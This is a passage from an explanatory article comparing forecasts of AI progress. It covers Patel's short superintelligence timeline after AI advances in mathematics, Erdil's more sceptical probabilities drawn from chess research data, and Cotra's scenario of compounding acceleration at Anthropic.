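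The most famous problems cost more. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it put millions of dollars' worth of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model, or the decades of human mathematics it learned from. So the results can't show whether research productivity in mathematics rose or fell once all the inputs are counted, though one more attempt clearly costs very little now.

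### What Patel and Erdil expect

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

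Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of computer chess, is more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's published research relies on long records of inputs and outputs, and the estimate of r for chess, its best-measured case, was slightly below the threshold.

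The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because matching the best experts is different from automating all work, and a one-in-five chance before 2029 is substantial. Patel's evidence is recent and dramatic, but it comes from a field where answers are easy to check. The chess record separates research effort from difficulty much better, but it involves human developers and a program that does none of its own research.

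Cotra describes a much faster path, in which a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. The public evidence for compounding is limited to one speed-up at one company, and at least part of that speed-up had causes other than AI. A better test would be whether Anthropic's progress speeds up again by late 2027, and by how much relative to its staff and compute. METR could measure that with the same access, but the public would learn the answer only if Anthropic let METR publish the inputs.
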